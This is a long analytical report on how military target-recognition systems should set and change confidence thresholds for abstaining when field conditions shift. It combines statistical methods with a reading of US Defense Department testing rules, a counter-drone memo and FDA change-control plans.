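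The range labels may be unrepresentative if, for example, testers labelled only the vehicles they could easily identify. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) corrects for selective labelling and a new mix of inputs at the same time. Like the other weighting methods, it assumes covariate shift, so it can't correct for the look-alike in theater B.

### Correcting the class frequencies

If each vehicle type looks the same as before but some types have become more common, the weights should depend on the class. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the new frequencies from the recognizer's own answers, even if many of those answers are wrong:

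1. On the test data, count how often the recognizer gives each label to each true class.
2. In the theater, count how often it gives each label, including the top labels of candidates on which it abstains.
3. Find the class frequencies that would produce those counts.

In the earlier example with tanks and trucks, the recognizer labels 90% of tanks and 10% of trucks as tanks, and it gives that label to 26% of field candidates. If t is the share of tanks in the theater, then

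0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.26

and t is 0.2. Tanks made up half of the range data, so each one gets a weight of 0.4 and each truck a weight of 1.6. Engineers can then choose a threshold on the weighted data.

The estimate is less precise when the recognizer confuses the classes more often. For the recognizer above, a 1-point error in the 26% changes t by 1.25 points. If the recognizer labelled 60% of tanks and 40% of trucks as tanks, the same error would change t by 5 points. If it couldn't distinguish them at all, the equation would have no unique solution, and Lipton and colleagues exclude that case.

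These methods also assume that the test data contained every class found in the theater and that no class has changed its appearance. Camouflage breaks the second assumption. Suppose half of the vehicles are still tanks, but nets have reduced the share of tanks that the recognizer labels correctly from 90% to 50%. The recognizer then labels 30% of candidates as tanks, and the equation gives t = 0.25. Engineers would conclude that half of the tanks had left and would lower the scores for "tank", even though tanks were as common as before. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a more recent method, which still assumes that each class looks the same.

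### Continuous adjustment

The theater may change faster than engineers can collect a new sample. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust a classifier or predictor after every case. Their method returns a set of possible answers and makes the next set larger if the last one missed the truth, or slightly smaller if it didn't. A similar rule for declarations would be

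new threshold = old threshold + γ × (e − r)

where e is 1 if the last checked declaration was wrong and 0 if it was right, r is the error limit and γ sets the size of each step. With r at 2% and γ at 0.005, each error raises the threshold by 0.0049 and each right answer lowers it by 0.0001, so 49 right answers cancel one error. A larger γ responds faster to a change but makes the threshold less stable.

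Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the volatility of 12 stocks, and it stayed near its 90% target for all of them. They highlight four of the stocks because a fixed method clearly failed on those. During the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the fixed method failed on Fannie Mae while theirs stayed near its target. A stock's true volatility is known the next day, but a crew may wait months to learn what a vehicle was, or never find out.

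Their guarantee holds for any kind of shift, but only as an average over time. After T cases, the average error differs from the target a by at most

(the larger of a and 1 − a, plus γ) ÷ (γ × T)

if the method starts at its target. For a target of 2% and γ of 0.005, this is 197 ÷ T, so guaranteeing an average within 1 point takes 19,700 cases. At 12 vehicles a day, that is four and a half years. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces it to about six months but makes each adjustment ten times as large. This is a worst-case limit, and the average may settle much sooner.

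An error rate that is correct on average can still hide a period of frequent errors. Ninety days without an error followed by ten days at a 20% error rate would average 2%, if the number of cases per day stayed the same. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee about the average as weaker than the usual one for the same reason.

The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to selective error, either. A set that contains every possible label can't be wrong, so the original method can always reduce its error rate by returning more labels. An abstaining system could count abstentions as correct, but the 2% would then apply to all candidates, which at 40% coverage would allow 5% of declarations to be wrong. If only checked declarations count, the threshold could rise above every score. The system would then stop making declarations, leaving no correct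 ones to lower the threshold again. Engineers could fix this by also checking some of the withheld answers.

Most methods of this type need the true label at every step, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), which develops one for partial feedback. Other recent work deals with delays:

- *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows labels to arrive up to D cases late, but parts of its guarantee become D times looser, and it discards labels that arrive later still.
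- *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) chooses when to request a label. If answers can take up to 30 cases to arrive, it runs 30 copies of the method, and each copy handles every thirtieth case.

With 12 vehicles a day and a two-month delay, D would be about 720, which would make the guarantee too loose to be of much use to a crew.

An enemy who knows about the adjustment can exploit it by driving trucks openly past the sensor. After 1,000 right answers on those trucks, the threshold would fall by 0.1, say from 0.85 to 0.75, and decoys that score 0.80 would pass. The enemy could also use decoys to raise the threshold. If the system declared 20 decoys and auditors exposed them, the threshold would rise by almost 0.1 and the analysts would have more work.

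Any threshold set on field data is somewhat exposed to this. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) studies an attacker who alters a few of the cases used to set a threshold, and calculates limits on the damage. When engineers set a threshold by rank, as in rate matching, altering five cases can move it by at most five places in the sorted list. That is 5 percentage points of coverage in a sample of 100, but 0.05 points in a sample of 10,000. Engineers can also limit how far the threshold may move without human review, although this slows its response to real changes.

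### Abstaining on unfamiliar images

Engineers can keep the old threshold and add a rule that the system abstains on any image too unlike the test data. This requires no field labels, but it can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose 700 of 1,000 candidate vehicles have snow on them and the rule excludes them all. If the system also abstains on 20% of the other 300, its abstention rate is 76%. If it would have identified about 60% of the snowy vehicles correctly, people must now review about 420 images that the system would have gotten right.

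Kalai and Kanade point out that a system that abstains wherever the training data don't settle the answer may abstain on everything, even when the field data come from the same distribution as the training data. Their own algorithm avoids this by choosing its abstentions to minimize the worst loss consistent with the training labels.

They also show that two distributions can differ greatly without requiring much abstention. If no image is more than k times as common in the field as in training, their bound on the loss has no term for the distance between the distributions. Instead, the term that shrinks with more training data is multiplied by k. In theater A, obscured views are three times as common as on the range, so three times as much training data would offset the change in this bound. No such k exists for a kind of vehicle that never appeared in training, and more data from the old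 range wouldn't help.

The guarantee also covers deliberate attacks. Suppose an enemy who knows the algorithm replaces 10% of the field images with anything they choose, and an abstention is weighted one-fiftieth as heavily as an error. The replacements add at most as much loss as errors on 0.2% of all the images. Misidentifying every replacement would add fifty times as much.

This result requires the true class of every image, including the replacements, to follow a single rule from a family that the designer knows. A decoy that produces the same image as a real tank violates this requirement, because the same image would need two labels. Kalai and Kanade also rely on a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule in the family, which engineers can only approximate for a large neural network. A practical system would more likely use a simple measure of distance, which lacks the guarantee.

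### When no threshold is enough

A threshold can only separate right answers from wrong ones if their scores differ. Suppose the new vehicle's scores in theater B have the same distribution as those of the known vehicles. The new vehicle then makes up a tenth of the declarations at every threshold, and every declaration about it is wrong, so selective error can't fall below 10%, however many cases the system passes to people.

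An audit can show whether a higher threshold would reduce selective error. Suppose auditors check 300 declarations, find 36 errors, and split the declarations into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half. If each half contains 18 errors, a threshold that removed the lower half would halve the number of declarations but leave selective error at 12%. If the lower half contains 33 of the errors, the same threshold would reduce selective error to 2%, though engineers would need a fresh sample to confirm it.

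Rescaling the scores can't help if it preserves their order. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against histogram binning, a common correction that replaces all scores within a range with one value. If every score between 0.80 and 0.90 becomes 0.83, a threshold must accept or reject all of those answers together, even if the ones near 0.90 are much more reliable.

A better confidence score may be enough. Rabanser and Papernot link a score's quality to whether a second model can predict the recognizer's mistakes. If a second model, trained and tested on separate labelled field cases, predicts them better than the current score does, engineers can use its output as the new score without changing the recognizer's labels. If it doesn't, they probably need new information, such as another sensor, or a better recognizer. Either change goes beyond recalibrating the threshold because it alters how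 the answers are ranked, so engineers have to choose the threshold again.

Engineers need to retrain the recognizer when it has no class for an object, such as a new type of vehicle, or when its forced-choice accuracy is so low that it would have to abstain on most cases even with an ideal score. Adding a class requires enough labelled images to train on, and the retrained system needs a separate labelled sample to set its threshold, because its scores may be on a different scale. Until the retrained system is ready, engineers can withdraw the recognizer or limit it to conditions in which it still works.

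Withdrawing one label may be enough to lower the selective error. Suppose the system always labels the new vehicle in theater B "T-72", and real T-72s make up 1,000 of the 9,000 known vehicles. If the system declares T-72s as often and as accurately as other known vehicles, it makes about 1,600 T-72 declarations, of which 816 are wrong. Withdrawing the label leaves 6,400 declarations with 128 errors. Selective error returns to 2% and the abstention rate rises to 36%, but analysts must now identify every suspected T-72 themselves.

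## What do current rules require when conditions or thresholds change?

The public US rules for military AI require monitoring and some retesting when a system or its surroundings change, but they set no limit on abstention or selective error. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that select targets or help an operator do so. Neither document mentions abstention or a threshold on a recognizer's confidence, so more general wording determines whether resetting a threshold or moving to a new theater counts as a change.

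### Which recognizers the rules cover

The manual covers AI systems that the department acquires, armed or not. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, as most target recognizers do. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it excludes unarmed platforms. It classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software found and identified them first. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can stop it. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, a process the directive calls senior review.

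| Use of the recognizer | Manual | Directive's testing rules | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels images from an unarmed drone for analysts | Yes | No | No |
| Suggests targets on an armed drone, and the operator chooses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Directs a gun defending a base against incoming missiles, under an operator's supervision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selects and attacks vehicles on its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |

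The gun is exempt from senior review because it has a supervising operator, attacks objects rather than people, and responds to attacks that leave little time to decide.

A recognizer on an unarmed drone can influence a strike if its labels reach the people or software choosing the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that software able to select targets and direct weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Under that definition, a targeting network could need senior review even if it carries no weapon, but a recognizer that only labels images for an analyst probably wouldn't need it.

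### Plans and triggers for new testing

The manual assigns most of the duties after fielding to the program manager, who runs the acquisition, and to the test organizations. It specifies what they must plan for but lets them decide most of what the plans contain.

| Subject | Duty | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | The program manager must write criteria that will trigger new testing and reporting after fielding | Which measurements to use, and at what levels |
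| Monitoring | The test strategy must include a plan to identify changes in design or environment that may require more testing | Which changes are large enough |
| Repeated measurement | The strategy must list the metrics to re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change | Whether the abstention rate is one of them |
| Data drift | Testers must enable its timely detection | How much drift matters, and what "timely" means |
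| Response | Testers must support monitoring and control of the fielded system | Automatic alerts, disengagement and a return to earlier versions are examples |

A weak trigger could apparently satisfy the first of these duties. For example, a program manager could require new testing whenever the abstention rate crosses its control limits. Theaters A and C would then trigger testing, but theater B, which has the most errors, would do so only by chance. A trigger based on random audits of declarations would catch theater B, but the manual doesn't require such audits.

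The test strategy must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. If testers pool all the vehicle types and every candidate belongs to one of them, precision is one minus selective error, and

coverage = recall ÷ precision

| | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
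| Range | 98% | 78.4% | 80% |
| Theater A | 95% | 57% | 60% |
| Theater C | 99% | 59.4% | 60% |

A program that reports both pooled figures has therefore disclosed its abstention rate, even though the manual doesn't require it to. Accuracy is less informative because the manual defines it as the percentage of correct predictions over a data set, without specifying how to count abstentions. On the range, accuracy would be 98% if testers left abstentions out and 78.4% if they counted them as failures. It could also mean forced-choice accuracy.

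The manual gives returning to an earlier version as an example of a response to poor performance, but this is safe only if engineers also restore the earlier threshold. Suppose an update compresses the scores and engineers lower the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 to match. If they later restore the old recognizer but keep the new threshold, the system will declare answers scoring between 0.75 and 0.85, which it used to pass to people.

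It is uncertain how far programs carry out such plans. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Of ten officials working on ten military AI projects, three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the department has more than 300, so the survey doesn't establish how common the problem is. The manual requires a monitoring plan, but the GAO compared the projects with a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which encourages monitoring but, as the review's director pointed out, isn't a department instruction.

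### A new threshold

The directive requires appropriate testing of "any further changes to the system" after initial operational testing, to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. A threshold stored in a weapon's software is part of the system on any ordinary reading, so a new value should count as a change. But a program office might argue that the threshold is an operator's control that testers have already tried across its whole range, so adjusting it is using the system as tested. The directive doesn't settle which view is right.

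It also doesn't define "critical safety features". The threshold is arguably one in a weapon that attacks whatever it identifies as a target, because it determines how many wrong declarations can become attacks. In theater A, lowering the threshold to restore the old abstention rate would add wrong declarations, while raising it to restore the old selective error would reduce them. Raising it is still a change to the system, but it is much less likely to degrade safety, so the "appropriate" testing could presumably be lighter.

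The directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives. It expressly rejects achieving the lowest risk by never engaging targets, so it doesn't favor the highest possible threshold. It gives no number for an acceptable level, and it uses the word "threshold" only in a passage that assigns research officials to set minimum levels of risk and reliability.

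The directive could also require more extensive testing, because the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the department's operational testing, can order tailored tests of each new or revised "operating state". The directive defines this as a variable or set of variables reflecting the system's status. That is broad enough to include a threshold, though the term more naturally means a mode such as searching, tracking or attacking. Changes to how a system can move between these states may require the whole system to undergo operational testing again. A new threshold would probably not trigger this last requirement, because it changes how often a weapon goes from searching to attacking but not whether it can.

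For a recognizer on an unarmed drone, only the manual applies. It requires testers to support evaluation of any change in the system's effectiveness or suitability during operations, and gives deliberate model updates and model drift as examples. Recalibrating a threshold doesn't change the model, so it isn't strictly a model update. But the list of examples isn't exhaustive, and recalibration can change both the error rate and the number of cases analysts have to review. Test plans must also identify how the inputs or outputs of AI components have been modified over time. A threshold determines which outputs reach the user as names, so a careful program would record each threshold value and the date it took effect.

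Continuous adjustment fits these rules poorly. The method that raises or lowers the threshold after every checked declaration could change a weapon's settings a dozen times a day. If each adjustment counted as a separate change to the system, engineers would have to test every one, which would make the method impractical. They could instead treat the adjustment rule as part of the design and test how the weapon behaves under it. The directive doesn't address this approach. The manual comes closest, since it requires testers to characterize unexpected behavior as a system learns and changes in response to its input data.

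### The old threshold in a new theater

A move to a new theater can require more testing even if the software stays the same. The directive requires the military service or agency that owns a weapon to monitor for changes in the system's design or operational environment that call for additional testing, to maintain sufficient confidence that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements. This duty covers a new threshold and, just as clearly, an existing threshold used in new conditions, such as snowy ground.

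But a new environment doesn't automatically require new tests. Someone has to judge that confidence is no longer sufficient, and the directive doesn't specify how to measure confidence or how much is enough. In theater B, a service watching the terrain, the weather and the abstention rate would see little reason to act.

Commanders also have a duty to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval. Read strictly, this would bar a commander from taking a weapon tested only on dry ground into a winter campaign. A looser reading would allow it as long as the weapon did the same job under the same procedures. A commander can follow either reading only if the test report describes the conditions in enough detail. A 20% abstention rate would be little help without the share of obscured views, the sensor settings or the vehicle types.

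The manual covers more of the relevant changes. It says the metrics for re-evaluation must account for new sensors, new data and a rapidly changing threat. The sensor setting that lowered scores in theater C plausibly falls under new sensors, and the look-alike vehicles in theater B are clearly a changing threat. The manual also requires an independent test set that developers never see, with some examples unlike the training data. If testers report those examples separately, the test set could reveal part of a theater's effect before deployment. Suppose a system abstains on 20% of 9,000 familiar candidates and 60% of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. The combined rate is 24%, which would be a poor baseline for either kind.

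The directive also includes a rule that resembles abstention. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from an operator. This rule depends on where and when the weapon is operating, whereas a confidence threshold depends on the recognizer's score for an image. A weapon outside its permitted area would have to stop even if its recognizer gave a target a score of 0.99, but the rule wouldn't prevent a high-scoring error inside that area.

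### When a change needs senior approval

Weapons subject to senior review need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the fielding decision.

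A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if it meets two conditions. Its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures must "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, and the difference must put it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Whether a change of terrain requires new approvals can therefore depend on how broad the earlier approval was. If officials approved attacks on armored vehicles in open desert, a winter forest is outside the scope, but it might be inside if they
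 didn't name the terrain, even though selective error would be just as high.

Changing only the threshold seems unlikely to make the algorithm substantially different, because the recognizer still gives every image the same label and score. But the threshold may also determine which decisions the weapon makes and which it leaves to its operator. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks the vehicles it identifies and passes the rest to a person. Lowering the threshold in theater A to restore the old abstention rate would transfer 200 of every 1,000 decisions from people to the weapon. The directive requires designs that allow appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, so the officials who approved the original division of decisions might reasonably want to review the new one.

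The directive is less clear about whether an unmodified weapon needs a new review when it goes to a new theater. It lists a different intended environment among the reasons for a new review, but it applies that list to "modified versions" and variants. This could mean that a new intended environment is itself a modification, or that an unchanged weapon keeps its approval and only the duties to monitor it and use it as tested remain. A service that is unsure can ask the department's working group on autonomous weapons whether the weapon needs a review. Outsiders can't easily tell how the group answers, because the department has said little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

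Before fielding, senior reviewers must confirm that the weapon has a regime for monitoring changes in its environment, data inputs and use, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so the duties to test changes and monitor the environment appear to remain. But it could remove the check on the monitoring regime during a hurried deployment, when monitoring is most useful.

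### Counter-drone systems

A more recent memo tries to prevent unnecessary repeat safety reviews of counter-drone equipment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on September 28, 2026, to speed up defenses against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that it concerns military bases, critical infrastructure and other domestic assets. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, if a weapon's configuration and use case haven't changed, a service may repeat its safety review only if it can identify a material change that has introduced a new risk.

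Engineers usually treat a threshold as a configuration setting, so changing it arguably creates a different configuration that the services are free to review again. But ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarizes the rule as covering the same system and use case, without mentioning configuration. If officials apply it that way, anyone who wants a new review would have to show that the threshold change is material and creates a new risk. Lowering a threshold could meet that test by increasing false declarations. Raising it could let more hostile drones through, but a weapons safety review might not consider that risk, even though it is serious for the base.

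Moving a system to a new base without changing its threshold is harder to classify. Suppose a recognizer that distinguishes drones from birds moves from a desert base to a coastal one, where gulls are common. The system and configuration are the same, and "defending a base against small drones" could describe the use case at both. The gulls may be a material change, but the best evidence that they create a new risk would be a higher error rate at the coastal base, which someone would first have to measure.

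The memo also makes it harder to delay or deny approval. Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk and explain any denial in writing. If they don't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. When testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk, the authorities are to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. They must also use relevant earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions, so tests at the desert base might support such an approval for the coastal one. The memo leaves the authorities to judge how much the gulls would weaken that comparison.

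Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo dated November 5. The new version removes references to a deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of the department's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Neither change affects the rule on repeated safety reviews.

Directive 3000.09 exempts many counter-drone systems at bases from senior review because an operator supervises them and they attack only drones. Its testing and monitoring duties still apply to any of these systems that are autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. A service could therefore be barred from repeating a safety review at a new base but still have to determine whether the new surroundings make operational testing necessary.

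### Revisions to the directive

President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but no updated text appears to have become public by the end of November. The 2023 version is therefore the latest available for judging a new threshold or theater.

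The order doesn't specify how the retesting rules should change. It calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Its definitions do reflect the difference between a test range and a theater. "Reliability" means performing as required under given conditions, while "robustness" includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions. A selective error of 2% on the range is evidence of reliability but only weak evidence of robustness.

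One provision requires the government to ensure that no company can, without federal knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system on which the government's forces depend. A contractor that could reset a recognizer's threshold remotely might have that ability. Whether the reset was material would presumably depend on its effect. A change from 0.85 to 0.84 could matter a great deal if thousands of candidates scored between the two values, and hardly at all if none did.

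Congress may also write some of these rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on June 10 that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. The bill would require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, which should include the threshold in force at the time. The operational testing office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

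The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Crews in one theater could then learn about a tank wrongly declared in another, but only if someone discovered the error.

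## When should a threshold be changed in the field, and how can the change be approved in time?

The current rules leave each program to decide how to respond to an alarm. Moving the threshold is the right response to only some of the changes that can trigger one. A crew can rule out other causes within hours, while an audit of declarations may take weeks, so the order of the checks affects how soon the crew can act.

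### From an alarm to a decision

A workable sequence has five steps:

1. Compare the sensor settings, software version, prescreener setting and stored threshold with the approved ones. If someone has changed a setting by mistake, restore it and leave the threshold alone.
2. Start auditing a random sample of declarations on the same day, because this takes longest.
3. Meanwhile, split the abstention rate by sensor, area and class, and look through the cases analysts have reviewed for unfamiliar vehicles or new kinds of concealment.
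4. Use the audit to decide whether to keep, raise or lower the threshold, retrain the recognizer or withdraw it.
5. Check the result on fresh cases and start a new chart with a new baseline.

Skipping the first step can leave the threshold too low once the underlying problem is fixed. Suppose the low scores in theater C come from a setting entered incorrectly, and the crew lowers the threshold to compensate. When a technician corrects the setting a week later, the scores rise again, and the lowered threshold now admits, say, 1,000 of the 2,000 candidates that the system withheld on the range. If 15% of those answers are wrong, selective error is 3.4% instead of 2%.

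For the fourth step, the findings suggest these actions:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| A wrong setting or faulty sensor | Repair it and keep the threshold |
| A permanent change that rescaled the scores without reordering them | Move the threshold to match the old abstention rate |
| Error within the limit, and analysts can handle the cases | Keep the threshold |
| Error above the limit, mostly in answers just above the threshold | Raise the threshold |
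| Error above the limit at every score, mostly under one label | Withdraw that label and retrain |
| Error above the limit at every score, under many labels | Withdraw the recognizer and retrain |
| Error well below the limit, and analysts have too many cases | Consider lowering the threshold |

An audit of 100 declarations takes two weeks at about seven a day from one drone in theater A, so the crew also needs an interim measure. The crew could temporarily raise the threshold or require a second source, such as another sensor, before anyone acts on a declaration. Requiring a second source is safer when the cause is unknown, because it might also expose the look-alike in theater B.

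Only parts of this sequence are established practice. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied the testing of AI in the Department of the Air Force (DAF). Their chapter *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) treats regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work, as a requirement after anyone retrains a model in the field. The rest has a mixed basis:

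| Part of the sequence | Basis |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, with criteria for new testing | The Pentagon's testing manual requires a plan |
| Regression testing after retraining | Established practice |
| Disengaging a system or restoring an earlier version | The manual gives both as examples |
| Checking the equipment first | Ordinary fault-finding, but its place in this sequence is an inference |
| Auditing declarations at random | Inference from statistics |
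| Choosing to keep, raise or lower the threshold | Inference from the worked examples |

### Why raising and lowering differ

If nothing else changes, raising the threshold can't increase the number of wrong declarations, because it can only remove declarations. Lowering it can't reduce that number, and any declarations it adds are the ones the recognizer was least sure of. If a crew must act before the audit is complete, raising the threshold therefore usually carries less risk of a wrong declaration.

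Analysts must review every case in which the system withholds a declaration. Suppose the sensors in theater A supply 1,000 candidates a day and analysts can review 500. At the old threshold, they receive 400 cases a day and keep up. At the threshold that restores the old selective error, they receive 600, and the backlog grows by 100 a day. After ten days, a new case waits two days for review, and the vehicle has probably moved by then.

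Analysts also make mistakes, so a higher threshold can increase the total number of wrong labels. In theater A, the higher threshold withholds 200 declarations a day, 22 of which would have been wrong. If analysts were right 84% of the time, as in the Bloomberg figures on Maven, they would mislabel 32 of those 200. The total would rise by 10 wrong labels a day, even though the system's selective error would fall. The real result could be better, because the 84% comes from other images and analysts can get a second view or decline to name a vehicle. A program should therefore measure the analysts' error rate on withheld cases before it counts a higher threshold as safer.

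Raising the threshold helps even less in theater B, where selective error never falls below 10%. If the crew raised it enough to halve the number of declarations, the remaining ones would be almost as likely to be wrong as before, and analysts would have 4,000 more cases to review. Withdrawing the affected label addresses the problem more directly.

For a system that defends a base, abstaining can be as dangerous as a wrong declaration. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to identify each drone on which the system abstains, and drones arrive 60 seconds after detection. The operator can handle one or two abstentions, but five at once would take 100 seconds, so some drones would arrive before the operator had identified them.

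Lowering the threshold is also sometimes safe, as in theater C once engineers have confirmed that the sensor setting is permanent and has only rescaled the scores.

A commander may also want a lower threshold because delay has become more harmful, even though the recognizer works as well as before. If the penalty for abstaining rises from one-fiftieth of the penalty for an error to one-twentieth, the best rule accepts answers with up to a 5% chance of being wrong instead of 2%. Field data can't prove or disprove a judgment about how large these penalties should be. Someone with authority over the system's use has to make that judgment openly, and engineers shouldn't record it as a recalibration.

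### Approving a range of thresholds in advance

An authority could approve a range of thresholds before deployment, together with the conditions for moving within it. This is an inference from the problem and from the medical practice described below, not something in the Pentagon's directive or testing manual. An approval might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Named condition | Approved thresholds | To raise | To lower | Approval lapses |
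|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ground, original sensor | 0.80 to 0.95 | Crew decides and reports it the same day | 149 random cases above the new value, all labelled correctly | After 90 days |
| Snow, original sensor | 0.90 to 0.97 | Same | Same | After 30 days |
| Any other sensor | None | New testing | New testing | Does not apply |

The 149 cases are the error-free sample needed for a 2% limit when the crew tests a single value chosen in advance.

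Testers would have to cover the whole range of thresholds in each condition. For ten thresholds and the same 2% limit, that takes at least 263 error-free declarations per condition, even at the strictest threshold. A program could probably do this for a few conditions, but not for every combination of terrain, weather, sensor and viewing angle.

The crew must be able to tell which condition applies without knowing the targets' true identities, as it can with snow, sensor mode and viewing angle. But it can't observe whether the enemy has introduced a good decoy, so theater B would fall within almost any range of conditions that officials defined by terrain and weather. The approval therefore also needs audits and an expiry date.

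Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), who work at the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, support both limits in more general terms in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope", and make it depend on continued oversight, including revalidation at intervals or after particular events. A software update or a captured vehicle of an unknown type would be a good reason to end an approval early.

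The approval must also specify what happens when it expires. Returning to the previous threshold is cautious only if the last change lowered it. If the crew in theater A had raised the threshold, going back would increase wrong declarations from 8 to 30 per 1,000 candidates. A safer default is to keep the stricter threshold or, where a growing backlog would be dangerous, to stop using the declarations.

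Each change needs a record that ties the threshold to the software version, sensor setting, named condition, audit results, approving officer and expiry date.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already approves some software changes in advance. A 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

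- **Description:** a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The plan explains whether people or software will make each change, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at some sites. For local changes, it names the conditions that justify them.
- **Protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
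- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts.

If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. To protect against gradual decline, the protocol should also compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose a military program allowed each new threshold to have a selective error 1 percentage point higher than the last. Five changes could raise the error from 2% to 7% without failing a test. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original would keep the error from rising above 3%.

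The plan's format is only a recommendation, but an authorized plan is legally binding. If a manufacturer departs from it, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the agency can seek seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application. The plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the agency asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning it to an earlier version.

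One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the choice of a threshold. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer release a retrained version without a new application if it reduces false alarms and keeps its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within a set margin of the original's. When another retrained version turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to claim this ability, because the plan included no method for testing it. A military plan could likewise set two conditions for a new threshold, a limit on selective error and a minimum coverage.

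Antibiotic tests are an even closer parallel. Many measure how much of a drug it takes to stop a bacterium from growing, then use a cutoff called a breakpoint to separate "susceptible" from "resistant". A new breakpoint changes the result but not the measurement, much as a new threshold changes a declaration but not the score behind it. Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance*, a consultancy's copy of the agency's text, describes 2023 guidance on using change control plans to update breakpoints. The practice of approving the method for a change in advance is older than AI. In a draft covering devices generally, the FDA gives the example of manufacturers that change an expiration date without a new application by following methods in a previously cleared application.

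The precedent is weaker for thresholds that adjust themselves. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. But in November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had authorized change control plans but not yet any adaptive AI devices, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

These plans are harder to apply to combat than to medicine. The agency expects test data to represent the patients and places where a device will be used. A manufacturer can collect data from more hospitals, but testers can't collect data on disguises an enemy hasn't used yet. Doctors can also often confirm a diagnosis later with another test, while the military may never learn what a destroyed vehicle was.

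An enemy who learns the approved range of thresholds may also design decoys to beat it. If the range ends at 0.95, a decoy that scores 0.96 will pass at every threshold the crew is allowed to use. Officials would have to keep the range secret, and crews would need permission to withdraw a label at any time.

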